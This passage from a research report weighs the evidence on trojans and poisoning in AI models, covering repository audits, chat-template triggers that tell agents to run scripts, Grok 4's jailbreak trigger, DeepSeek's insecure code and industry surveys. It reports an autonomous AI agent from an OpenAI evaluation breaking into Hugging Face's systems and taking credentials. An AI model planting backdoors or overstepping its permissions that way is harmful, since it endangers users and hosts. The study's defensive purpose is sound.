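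Only two of those 13 repositories posed as usable models. Nine held malformed files for testing how other software would react, and two were for storing stolen data. An auditor could therefore correctly report either 13 malicious repositories or two malicious models. None of the 13 is among Malspark's five, because Hugging Face had disabled them before the scan.

Earlier audits reported much larger numbers. JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and Verma and Patel cite a later JFrog count of 400 among more than a million models. Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that 51,700 models had unsafe or suspicious features.

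| Audit | What it covered | What it counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories (4.47 million versions) | Models with unsafe or suspicious features | 51,700 | 1 in 27 |
| JFrog, cited by Verma and Patel | Over a million models | Models containing malicious code | 400 | At most 1 in 2,500 |
| Malspark, November 2026 | 3.27 million repositories | Malicious GGUF models still online | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |

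Protect AI's share is about 24,000 times Malspark's. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference between "suspicious" and "malicious", since Hugging Face did not become that much safer in 19 months. Many older model files use pickle, a format from the Python programming language that can contain both data and instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. Honest developers sometimes use these instructions to set up a model, so a scanner that flags every risky instruction will flag many harmless models. JFrog said in 2025 that its closer analysis of the code removed more than 96% of the false alarms from other scanners on the site. JFrog sells such analysis, but the claim fits the numbers, because victims would be easy to find if one model in 27 really carried an attack.

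The units also differ. Protect AI counted 352,000 issues in its 51,700 models, or nearly seven per model, so quoting the number of issues instead of the number of models would make the problem look nearly seven times worse. It also counted everything it had found over about six months, while Malspark counted only what was still online on one day. A one-day count will be low for a site that removes malware quickly, even if a lot of malware passes through it.

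Malspark's low total of five is also limited by the scope of its search. The tool that accompanies the article checks GGUF files for altered templates and hidden data, so the total is little evidence about other formats. It is better evidence that these two methods were still rare in late 2026.

These audits all looked for model-file malware or altered templates, and none tested whether a model had learned a hidden rule. Malspark's tool can rebuild an infected file without the malware, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any trojan in them would remain in the cleaned file.

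### A trigger in the template

The second actor in Malspark's scan, called timdedid, used something much closer to a trojan. A language model receives a conversation as one long piece of text. A small program called the chat template assembles this text before each reply and can add instructions that the user never sees. In timdedid's models, the template checked the user's message for a particular phrase and, if the phrase was there, added a false instruction telling the model to download and run a script. This would work only if the model was acting as an agent with permission to run commands.

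Such a model acts like a trojaned one, but the hidden rule is in the template, not the weights. Replacing the template removes the attack completely, whereas Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet be sure of removing a trojan from the weights.

Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not appearing in the wild. They were discussing trojans in weights, so timdedid's models do not contradict them, but the models do show that somebody has now published models with a working trigger outside the laboratory. Security researchers had anticipated such attacks. Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in templates in July 2025, and Düzgün also cites a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues, who tested the method, including versions with trigger phrases, on 18 models and four programs for running them.

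An attacker can edit the template in minutes, without training data or expensive processors, and can be certain that the rule is there. Planting the same behaviour in the weights takes training and trials, and it may fail. But a template is readable text, so anyone who opens it can see the phrase and the instruction, and a scanner can search millions of templates in a day. An attacker who only wants to infect computers has little reason to alter the weights instead. Altering the weights becomes attractive when the victim is likely to inspect the files, or when the attacker wants a wrong answer from the model, such as a misread scan, rather than control of the computer.

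### Looking for trojans in the weights

Teams in the TrojAI programme built detectors that search for statistical oddities in a model's weights or try to reconstruct the trigger, and they ran some of them on models from public repositories. Reese and colleagues report that this work had "not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems to date".

This is the most direct evidence available on whether repositories contain trojans, and it makes a large campaign against popular models less likely. It is much weaker evidence about a single altered model with a few hundred users, which would not count as a coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. The detectors also often failed when the teams applied them to a different type of model, such as a language model instead of an image classifier. The programme did not evaluate them on models with more than seven billion parameters.

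False alarms are another obstacle to a full audit. In the programme's first 12 rounds of testing, between 1% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged as trojaned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. If an auditor ran equally good detectors on all the repositories that Malspark scanned, about 33,000 clean models would look trojaned even at the 1% rate. If five real trojans were among them, the auditor would have to investigate thousands of clean models to find each one. An analyst can check suspicious code by reading it, but cannot check a model's weights that way, and a trigger that the detector reconstructs may turn out to be a natural trojan. These difficulties help explain why companies publish counts of malware in repositories but no comparable count of trojans.

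### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's own systems. The attack began with a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company's software ran code hidden in the dataset while processing it. The intruder used that code to take over the machine it ran on, collected passwords and keys for other systems, and spread to several internal groups of computers over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent carried out the whole operation, and the company's log of it contained more than 17,000 events.

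On 21 July, OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused the intrusion at Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Hugging Face later published a 23-page report on the intrusion, with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, public datasets or Spaces, the apps that it hosts for users. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages, which it said it had "verified clean".

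"No evidence of tampering" is a weaker statement than "verified clean", and the difference matters for a site with millions of models. A host can compare each file's hash with an older record, but the comparison is reliable only if the intruder could not also change the record. The disclosure does not specify whether the stolen credentials would have allowed changes to public models. OpenAI's explanation makes deliberate sabotage less likely, since nobody appears to have set out to spread altered models. A state attacker with the same access might have wanted to spread them, and would have had a weekend to do so.

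The incident is therefore good evidence that outsiders can get into a major host's systems, which is part of the entry step, but it is not a case of a trojan reaching users.

### What signatures and safer formats stop

A digital signature can protect a model against some of these attacks. The publisher computes a hash of the files and signs it with a secret key. A user who has the publisher's matching public key can confirm that the files came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed them since. The check fails if an intruder alters the model on the host's servers. It also fails if a stranger takes over an abandoned account name and uploads a new model, because the stranger doesn't have the old owner's key. A model uploaded with a stolen publishing token would fail too, as long as the publisher kept the signing key somewhere else.

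Signatures are less useful against look-alike names. The owner of an account called "EleuterAI" could sign a model with a valid key, and a user would notice the deception only by checking whose key it was. Signatures also don't protect against an insider who is allowed to sign. Most users don't have even the basic protection that signatures can provide. Verma and Patel report that publishers rarely sign models, that few systems require hash checks, and that some signatures don't cover the weights or the other software that the model needs.

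ThreatRoundup recommends that developers set their programs to download one particular version of a model, which can protect them from later changes. A company that had done this with an early version of Mir2k's models would not have received the altered template, but it would still have had the hidden program on its disk. Fixing the version therefore helps most when somebody has examined that version first.

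Safer file formats are meant to stop code from running when a user opens a model. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular program for building models, block dangerous instructions in pickle files by default. The safetensors format stores the weights as plain numbers with a description of how they are arranged. Its loading software rejects any file with data left over, so Mir2k could not have attached a program to the end of one.

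Attackers have ways around the safetensors format. JFrog's second model contained no weights for a scanner to check. Its malicious code was in separate files, which run only if the user turns on a setting that trusts code from the repository. Models in safetensors also come with a chat template in a separate file, which an attacker can alter as easily as the one in a GGUF file. In 2021, researchers used a method called EvilModel to store malware in the weights themselves by changing the last digits of the numbers, with little effect on the model's accuracy. Another program still has to extract the malware.

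None of these formats can exclude a trojan. Safetensors will store and load a trojaned model's weights as faithfully as any others.

Verma and Patel propose the Model Artifact Trust Standard, a fuller record of where each model came from. It would list the sources of the training data, hashes of the weights, every round of fine-tuning, and the results of tests for hidden triggers. The record would be most useful after someone had discovered a trojan. A hospital may have no way to learn that its software descends from a particular model, and a reliable history would let the vendor trace every affected product. Before the discovery, the record's value depends on what the developer knows. A developer who unknowingly trained on an outsider's poisoned web pages could fill in the record honestly and sign the model. The hospital's checks would then confirm that the trojaned model was exactly the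 one the developer had published.

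## Case reports: tampering with systems in use

To show that a tampered model harmed anyone, someone has to detect an attack on a system in use and work out what happened.

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that nobody was seeing hidden triggers in the wild. They based this on scans of models in public repositories and on attacks that victims or researchers had made public. They described most of the public cases as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts at poisoning, and warned readers not to treat the absence of triggers as "a guarantee of safety".

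MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2020), which gives a rough count of cases. The July 2026 version contained 68 case studies. MITRE classes 50 of them as exercises, mostly attacks that researchers carried out to show what was possible, and 18 as incidents. The table sorts the incidents by what happened.

| What happened | Incidents | Example |
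|---|---|---|
| People fed abusive or altered material to a system that learned from it | 2 | Abusive messages to the chatbot Tay |
| Attackers fooled, or tried to fool, a working model | 5 | A fraudster wore wigs to pass a face check |
| Attackers tampered with software or model files | 4 | A fake email tool copied users' messages |
| People gained access to AI systems, copied a model or used AI in other attacks | 7 | Criminals resold access to language models |
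| Attackers planted a trojan in a model | 0 | |

The absence of trojans from MITRE's 18 incidents is weak evidence that attackers don't use them. If one in 20 real attacks on AI systems used a trojan, 18 attacks picked at random would include none about 40% of the time. MITRE's incidents are also not a random sample, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed.

MITRE also rates how far each technique has progressed. In July 2026 it rated data poisoning and model-file malware as "realized", but inserting a trigger and altering a model's chat template only as "demonstrated". Four months later, Malspark found the models with a trigger phrase in their templates. These models are the closest thing to a trojan in the wild since IARPA's statement, but no victim has come forward.

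MITRE lists one case submitted by Trend Micro as an exercise, although Trend Micro says it is based on "a real-world data poisoning attack" on a model in the cloud. Trend Micro had found more than 8,000 badly secured container registries, which store packaged software for companies to install. About 70% of them let strangers change the contents, and the registries contained over 1,000 AI models. An attacker could have altered those models, but MITRE does not report that anyone did.

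### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users sent it abusive messages, and it began to post racist tweets and deny the Holocaust. MITRE attributes the attack to users of the message board 4chan. Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours and apologised, blaming a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*.

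Data poisoning explains at most some of Tay's offensive tweets, although Tay is often cited as an example of it. Some of the tweets came from users who asked Tay to repeat their words, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016). Repeating a sentence on request involves no learning. Tay composed other tweets itself, and these may have reflected what users had taught it. Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 tweets and did not disclose the exact vulnerability, so outsiders cannot tell how many tweets had each cause.

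Microsoft's chatbot Tay did not contain a trojan. It insulted people who had not used a secret trigger, and Microsoft could see the problem within hours. The lasting damage was to Microsoft's reputation.

### Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal

Gmail users can mark messages as spam or not spam, and Google uses these reports to improve its filter. In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, described how spammers had exploited this by reporting large numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Reese and colleagues cite these attacks as an example of attackers gradually changing what a model treats as unwanted mail.

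Google could see the reports and the user accounts behind them, so its description is good evidence that the attempts took place. The harm is harder to judge, because Google did not publish how much extra spam reached users. The spammers were trying to poison the data with false labels, and nothing suggests that they used a trigger.

Spammers could, however, have tried to plant a trojan. If they reported only messages with a particular rare phrase as legitimate, the filter might learn to let through anything containing that phrase. They could then activate the trojan easily, since they write the messages the filter reads. This makes spam filters, like malware detectors, some of the more plausible targets for a real trojan.

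VirusTotal is a malware-sharing platform like the one in the experiments by Severi and colleagues. In a case that MITRE dates to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had submitted many samples to VirusTotal in a short time. The samples shared between 74% and 98% of their code, and all had the same compile time, the recorded time when the code was turned into a program. The researchers concluded that somebody had used a tool called metame to make many variants of a single file.

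Most of the variants would not run, but several security companies began to classify them as ransomware. MITRE concludes that the files poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family. The case confirms Severi and colleagues' assumptions that a stranger can get altered files into a shared collection and that security companies will label them as the stranger might expect.

Nobody has identified the person responsible or their motive. They may have been trying to poison a detector, or just testing metame. MITRE does not report that any detector became less accurate. The files taught models to classify broken programs as ransomware, which would most likely cause false alarms, whereas Severi and colleagues wanted a detector to treat malware as harmless.

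### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, responded to rumours on social media by confirming that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. It said that the intern had disrupted a research project but had not affected its commercial models, and that the rumours had exaggerated the damage. ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to a Chinese news report that Reuters cited.

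Reese and colleagues, who also rely on the Reuters story, describe the alleged method as manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. They acknowledge that little information is available. Most of the public information comes from the employer, which had reasons to blame the intern and play down the damage.

If the accusation is true, the case shows that even an intern at a large company can get enough access to interfere with training. But the intern is accused of disrupting the work, not of planting a trojan. Colleagues will eventually investigate a training run that keeps failing. Someone planting a trojan would want the run to succeed and the model to score well, so the company might not have caught them.

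The other insiders Reese and colleagues discuss, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, were accused of stealing code or trade secrets. An insider can sell stolen material or take it to a new job, whereas a trojan is useful only to someone who can later present the trigger.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 Russian websites that has published millions of articles. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network was aiming its articles at chatbots more than at human readers. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and said they repeated the claims about a third of the time.

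Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, doubts that the network has changed any model. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The few references to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered. The researchers called these gaps "data voids" and thought they explained the results better than deliberate manipulation of training data did.

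The choice of questions could account for much of the difference between a third and 5%. A tester who asks about obscure stories that only the Pravda sites have covered will get more false answers than one who asks about well-known events. NewsGuard did not release its prompts, so nobody can repeat its test exactly.

The two studies also do not establish how the claims reached the chatbots. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a chatbot could quote a Pravda article that was never in its training data. In that case, blocking the sites from its search results would solve the problem. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions with web search turned off, or by looking for the articles in open training sets.

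Poisoning on this scale is plausible. In the experiment by Alber and colleagues, 2,000 false articles measurably increased the harmful medical content a model produced. But commercial models learn from much more text, and true reports would compete with the false ones on any well-covered subject. Even if the network succeeded, it would have introduced a bias rather than a trojan.

### An accidental trigger in Grok 4

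Banerjee also describes a case that is closer to a trojan than any of these attacks. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, on GitHub and X (formerly Twitter). xAI trained its model Grok 4 on data from X, which contained many of these prompts. According to Banerjee, a short command containing Pliny's name was then enough to make the model ignore its safety rules.

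Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this, so the command would be a natural trojan. It would still be important evidence about deliberate attacks, because text an outsider posted publicly would have taught a commercial model to respond to a trigger, and the effect would have outlasted the company's later training. The similar trigger that Zhang and colleagues planted did not survive safety training, but Grok 4 is far more capable than their models.

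The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because Grok can search X while it answers and may have looked up Pliny's prompts instead of remembering them. A test with search turned off would show which it was. How the case came to light also matters, because a jailbreaker gains attention by publishing a command that works, while a spy or a thief would keep it secret.

### Political subjects and insecure code in DeepSeek-R1

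In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain politically sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike gave the model programming tasks and varied the background information, such as who would use the software. When the prompts contained no politically sensitive details, 19% of the model's programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

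CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code when these subjects came up, although the behavior resembles the trojan in *Sleeper Agents*, which made a model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave a certain year. Chinese rules require AI products to follow official political values. CrowdStrike hypothesized that training the model to comply had given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its programming, but did not test this.

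The small effect is consistent with an accident, since trojans in experiments often work more than 90% of the time, but it doesn't rule out sabotage. In a scenario Banerjee wrote, spies keep the number of flaws low enough to pass for a coding model's ordinary mistakes. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, only one of them on the political material, and compare the code they write. If that material contained no code and the difference still appeared, it could be explained without DeepSeek having planted anything.

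CrowdStrike tested the quality of code and did not report an attack that exploited any of the flaws. But a developer in Tibet faces the same extra risk whether or not anyone intended it.

### Using the biases of a deployed classifier

An attacker may not need to influence a model's training. *Everyone's a little bit racist*, published in October 2026, describes an attack on FalconsAI's image filter, which sorts pictures into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work). The attacker wants to use the filter for a different purpose, such as sorting faces by ethnicity.

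To do this, the attacker covers every face with the same mask, a pattern that brightens, recolours or distorts parts of the picture. With a suitable mask, the filter tends to label white faces "nsfw" and black faces "normal", so the attacker can read its answers as ethnic labels. A program finds the mask by trial and error. It starts with 32 random masks, tests them on 400 faces from each group, and combines and alters the best ones to make the next 32. It repeats this up to 1,000 times.

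The three resulting masks sorted new faces by ethnicity with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy. Masks for sorting faces by gender, or by whether the person was over 25, were only 64% to 66% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Slightly blurring, shifting, brightening or compressing the pictures reduced accuracy by at most about two percentage points, so such changes would not stop the attack.

In all 12 runs of the ethnicity task, the masks led the filter to label white faces "nsfw". The researchers suggest that the unsafe pictures in the filter's training data may have shown mostly white people, but they have not confirmed this. The method could therefore help a model's owner look for bias.

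The attack is less convincing in practice. Finding one mask can take about 26 million queries. The researchers could make them in about five hours because they ran their own copy of the filter. If an online service allowed each account 10,000 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need about seven years. The attacker also needs thousands of faces labelled by ethnicity, and could use them to train their own classifier instead.

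The attack doesn't meet this report's definition of a trojan, because the filter behaves as before for everyone else and the attacker only reinterprets its answers to pictures they have altered. The researchers did not attack a live service. But their result weakens the common assumption that a company can prevent all misuse of this kind by protecting its training data and weights.

### Why there is no confirmed case

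None of these cases involved a trojan planted in a working system's weights. Three explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

Two of MITRE's incidents show that attackers have easier methods than trojans. In Shanghai, two people got past the face recognition of the government's tax system. They bought personal details and photographs on the black market, used software to animate the photographs, and fed the video to the system through modified phones. They collected $77 million with fake invoices. In California, a man wearing wigs got past the identity checks of the company ID.me, using forged driving licences with matching photographs. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million.

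Neither scheme required access to training data. The criminals would have had to poison the face data, wait for the system to learn from it, and hope the trigger worked to get the same results with a trojan like the one triggered by sunglasses in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Thieves who want an organisation's data also have simpler options. In 2025, somebody published a copy of a tool that lets AI agents send email, waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released a version that secretly sent the publisher a copy of every message.

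This is the best-supported explanation for the behaviour of ordinary criminals. It applies less well to states, which may value a hidden weakness that lasts for years more than quick money. The evidence is also somewhat one-sided, because incidents enter MITRE's catalogue when they leave traces, as fraud and email theft do, and a working trojan might leave none.

Court records or seized messages showing that criminals had considered trojans and chosen something easier would support this explanation. So would a lack of demand for trojaned models in the criminal markets where sellers already offer ProKYC, a tool that uses fake video to get past identity checks. Trojans appearing after companies had blocked the easier methods would support it too.

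**Attackers use trojans, but nobody notices.** Even after the trigger appears, a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Banerjee points out that a trojan that inserted flaws into all American software would activate so often that testers would probably find it before release. One that responded only to an obscure phrase would be much harder to find, but would affect only code containing that phrase. Undetected trojans are therefore more likely to be narrow, aimed at a few chosen victims.

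That would suit an intelligence agency. Banerjee suggests that spies could insert the phrase into projects they have already broken into. Public incident lists and the TrojAI teams' scans would be unlikely to reveal such an operation, so this explanation remains possible for targeted attacks. It is much less plausible for a trojan that regularly causes crashes or large losses.

The best evidence that trojans have been used undetected would be an old model in which a better detector found a trigger, along with records showing who planted it. Banerjee proposes another check for developers who can prove that their stored training data has not changed since training. They could run all of it through the finished model and watch for dangerous behaviour. If an attacker had poisoned the data, the poisoned examples would contain the trigger and might activate the trojan. This would be expensive,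 and the developer would need some idea of what behaviour to look for. If many developers did it and found nothing, hidden trojans from poisoned data would seem less likely.

**Victims know but keep silent.** Banerjee notes that victims of sabotage are reluctant to admit it and attackers have no reason to publicise it. ByteDance commented publicly only after rumours had spread. Governments have even stronger reasons for secrecy. IARPA's public report, for example, could not have described a classified case.

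Tampering with a public model is hard to keep secret, however, because anyone can examine an open-weight model and security companies gain publicity by reporting what they find. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion into its systems within days. A bank or an army could more plausibly keep quiet about a trojan in a model it uses internally, but it would first have to find the trojan, which is difficult with current methods. Victims' silence is therefore probably a less common reason for missing reports than failure to detect the trojan.

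Leaked documents, lawsuits or insurance claims could show that victims had kept trojans secret. Anonymous surveys might reveal more attacks than companies admit publicly, if they covered trojans separately from malware and other poisoning. Confidential reports to a regulator would be better evidence, because investigators could examine the model. If such reports included plenty of malware and theft over several years but no trojans, secrecy would no longer be a good explanation for the lack of public cases.

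## Surveys of organisations that use machine learning

A company that would not publicly announce an attack might admit to one in an anonymous survey. Surveys can also show how many organisations rely on outside models and data, which lists of public incidents cannot. But respondents can report only the attacks they know about, and attackers try to keep trojans hidden from their victims.

### What organisations feared in 2020

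For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an early study from Microsoft, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, ten worked in cybersecurity, and none was a start-up.

The researchers asked each of the 28 organisations which of 11 attacks would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning and four chose a trojan. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation had only one choice, so at least one count is slightly off.) None chose an attack through the machine learning supply chain, even though 26 built their systems with existing toolkits or online services. Many security analysts assumed that the large companies behind popular toolkits had already tested them against such attacks.

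These answers measure fear, not experience. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning came first because of the publicity around Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which one financial technology company mentioned by name. Few of the organisations were in a position to recognise an attack. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. (The paper's introduction puts this at 25 of 28.)

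### How many practitioners had met an attack

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people, mostly industry practitioners. They recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities and did not pay them. They asked, "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes. The team asked those people to describe the most severe case, and few described an attack on machine learning.

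| What the respondent described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Inputs that fooled a working model | 3 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Other attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

None of the 24 described a trojan. Three described models being fooled, but two of them, both writing about self-driving vehicles, doubted that anyone had done it on purpose. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. The other was about workers labelling training data at a partner company who felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. That is a believable insider attack, but these workers wanted to hold the model back, so they had no use for a trigger.

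Two cases among 139 respondents is 1.4%. If the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been between 0.2% and 5%. The sample was not random, and the bias could go either way. Nine people declined to answer the questionnaire because they knew too little, had no exposure to the subject or thought it irrelevant, and another declined because of confidentiality. Up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, which could make attacks look rarer than they are.

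One respondent to the same survey said that "something kind of like a poisoning attack happened" when a very common family of malware distorted a model and made it worse than the previous version. The cause was a badly configured filter, but a colleague who had seen only the drop in performance might have reported an attack.

Grosse and colleagues also included a made-up threat among the real ones, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some said they were highly concerned about it. People who worry about an invented attack may also report an attack that did not happen.

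### What attackers could reach

In a second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners who could access their data and models, a question they were more likely to be able to answer. The team tried to exclude people who only used products such as ChatGPT. Just over half of respondents had models in production.

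To plant a trojan through the training data and later trigger it, an attacker must be able to change the data and give the model an input. By this measure, very few organisations were exposed, since only 6.6% of respondents said third parties had access to their training data, and only 4.7%, about 13 people, said third parties could also submit inputs.

But the measure covers only direct access. Among respondents who said their training data was inaccessible, about 42% took at least 1% of it from public sources such as the internet, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from them. An outsider could alter that material before the company collected it. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models trained by others, and only 24.3% said they used no outside models. Respondents who could have inherited a trojan from an outside model therefore outnumbered those who gave strangers the access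 needed for a direct attack by about ten to one.

Papers on trojan attacks often assume that the attacker can alter more of the training data than is likely in practice. Grosse and colleagues compared their survey results with 32 papers on trojans, 20 of which assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. In the survey, 30.3% of respondents used no public data and another 20.4% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Fewer than 11% took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. Even these figures overstate how much an attacker could alter, because nobody controls all of the public data that a company collects. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of one large image collection.

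This is a strong objection to experiments that poison a fifth of a dataset, but it does not apply to all trojan research. The number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share, as in the experiments where 57 pictures or 250 documents were enough. A company that takes 5% of a million training examples from the web collects 50,000 examples from strangers, and an attacker needs to supply only a few hundred of them.

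Respondents' data also differed from the data used in laboratory experiments. About 53% worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 numbers each. A loan application with 30 fields has fewer places to hide a trigger than a photograph, and changing even one field may change the correct answer. The team knew of no thorough security research on datasets with inputs this small and large numbers of examples. Success rates from experiments on faces and road signs may not apply to many of the models that companies use.

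In the survey, knowledge of AI security was not significantly linked to either restricting access to data or avoiding pretrained models. But people who knew more about AI in general, and those whose companies had used it for longer, tended to take less data from public sources.

The team recruited participants between April and July 2023, mostly in Europe and North America, so the figures are weak evidence about companies elsewhere and may be out of date. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, a more recent but much smaller academic survey, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of whom they had recruited through a conference in 2023. If attackers had poisoned one in 20 organisations, a random sample of 12 would include no victims about 54% of the time.

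### The claim that a quarter of firms were poisoned

Surveys by security companies are often larger and produce much higher numbers. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), written for the compliance company IO, contains a widely reported figure on poisoning. The polling firm Censuswide asked 3,001 people who work in information security, 2,000 in Britain and 1,001 in the United States, which kinds of security incident, if any, their business had been through in the past year. Of these respondents, 26% selected AI data poisoning.

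The wording varied as the figure spread. In Professional Security's *How data poisoning works*, an article from the people behind the poll, companies "say" they have experienced an incident. IO's press release announced that more than one in four organisations had "fallen victim" to poisoning, which it described as hackers "planting hidden backdoors, sabotaging performance, or manipulating outcomes". Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reported the attacks as fact. The 26% covers poisoning of every kind and does not show that any respondent had found a trigger, though a reader of the press release could easily conclude that a quarter of firms had found trojans.

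It is also hard to see how so many respondents could have known. To show that an attacker has poisoned a model, someone has to find the altered examples, rule out an honest mistake, and connect the examples to something the model did. Siva Kumar and colleagues had found that most security engineers could not detect attacks on machine learning and could see little of what was happening inside the systems. Tools may have improved in the five years between the studies, but the people Censuswide questioned did the same kind of job.

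Other answers in the same poll make the 26% figure less credible. Only 19% reported ransomware, which victims notice because the attacker demands money, so poisoning would have to be more common than one of the most familiar computer crimes. And 71% said their business had been fined over data protection in the past year, including 30% (about 900 respondents) who put the total above £250,000. Regulators usually publicise large fines, so hundreds of them in a single year would be hard to miss. Many respondents probably read the questions loosely or guessed. The 26% is evidence that security staff believe poisoning is happening, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often it happens.

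Other industry surveys count different things, which makes them hard to compare.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | Poisoning at any time, judged from their descriptions | 1.4% |
| Muncaster, for IO | AI data poisoning in the past year | 26% |
| Lakera, 2025 | Any security incident involving generative AI in the past year | 15% |
| Tenable and the Cloud Security Alliance, 2025 | Any AI-related breach | 34% |
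| Gartner | Any AI security incident | 41% |

The incidents in Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) were mostly hidden instructions in prompts, leaked data and biased answers. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Number of AI Security Incidents* (2025), the most common causes of AI security incidents in the Tenable survey of 1,025 people were software vulnerabilities (21%), flaws in AI models (19%) and insiders (18%). Flaws in AI models could include trojans as well as ordinary bugs.

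In Gartner's results, which appear in VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising*, 60% of the reported incidents were data compromises by someone inside the organisation, and 27% were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. If each affected organisation reported one incident, about 11% of all the organisations surveyed had suffered a malicious attack of that kind, which is less than half of IO's figure for poisoning alone.

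Some surveys measure concern instead of counting incidents, so their results are not evidence of attacks. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92% of security leaders were concerned about the use of AI agents.

### Errors in both directions

A survey can greatly overstate the number of attacks and still miss many of the real ones. Suppose attackers had carried out poisoning attacks on 30 of 3,000 organisations (1%), and half of the victims had noticed. Suppose also that a tenth of the other 2,970 had mistaken ordinary bad data for an attack. The survey would collect 15 true reports and 297 false ones, giving a rate of 10.4%, about ten times the true rate. It would also miss the 15 victims who hadn't noticed and answered "no".

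Respondents can make such mistakes in good faith because the terms are loosely defined. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of problems that developers discuss online, defines AI security issues to include "any adversarial or accidental conditions" that make a system less trustworthy. That definition covers pictures mislabelled by a careless contractor, and a manager who uses it might well report them as "data poisoning".

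Organisations are more likely to miss a trojan than other kinds of poisoning, because a trojaned model keeps passing its tests. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers formed a bell curve around 50, and the team discarded them as uninformative. If practitioners cannot say whether they would notice an attack, their reports of never having had one are weak evidence that none occurred.

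Detailed accounts of individual cases are more reliable than yes-or-no survey answers. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with new ones in a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices. Even published cases often lacked the details about the company and its system that would explain what the attacker wanted.

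### Who checks outside models

Surveys are much better evidence about reuse than about attacks, because developers know whether a model came from somewhere else and whose software they use. In the 2023 survey, 88.8% of respondents built models with open-source code and 36.5% with proprietary products. An attack through training software, like the malicious add-on that Rahaman and colleagues built, would therefore have many potential victims.

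Much less is known about testing. The 2022 questionnaire listed "security testing" among several general precautions, and the 2023 one had no question about it. Neither included a question about checking models from outside the organisation for hidden triggers. The closest figure is from 2020, when three of the 25 organisations that answered Siva Kumar and colleagues said they secured their machine learning systems at all.

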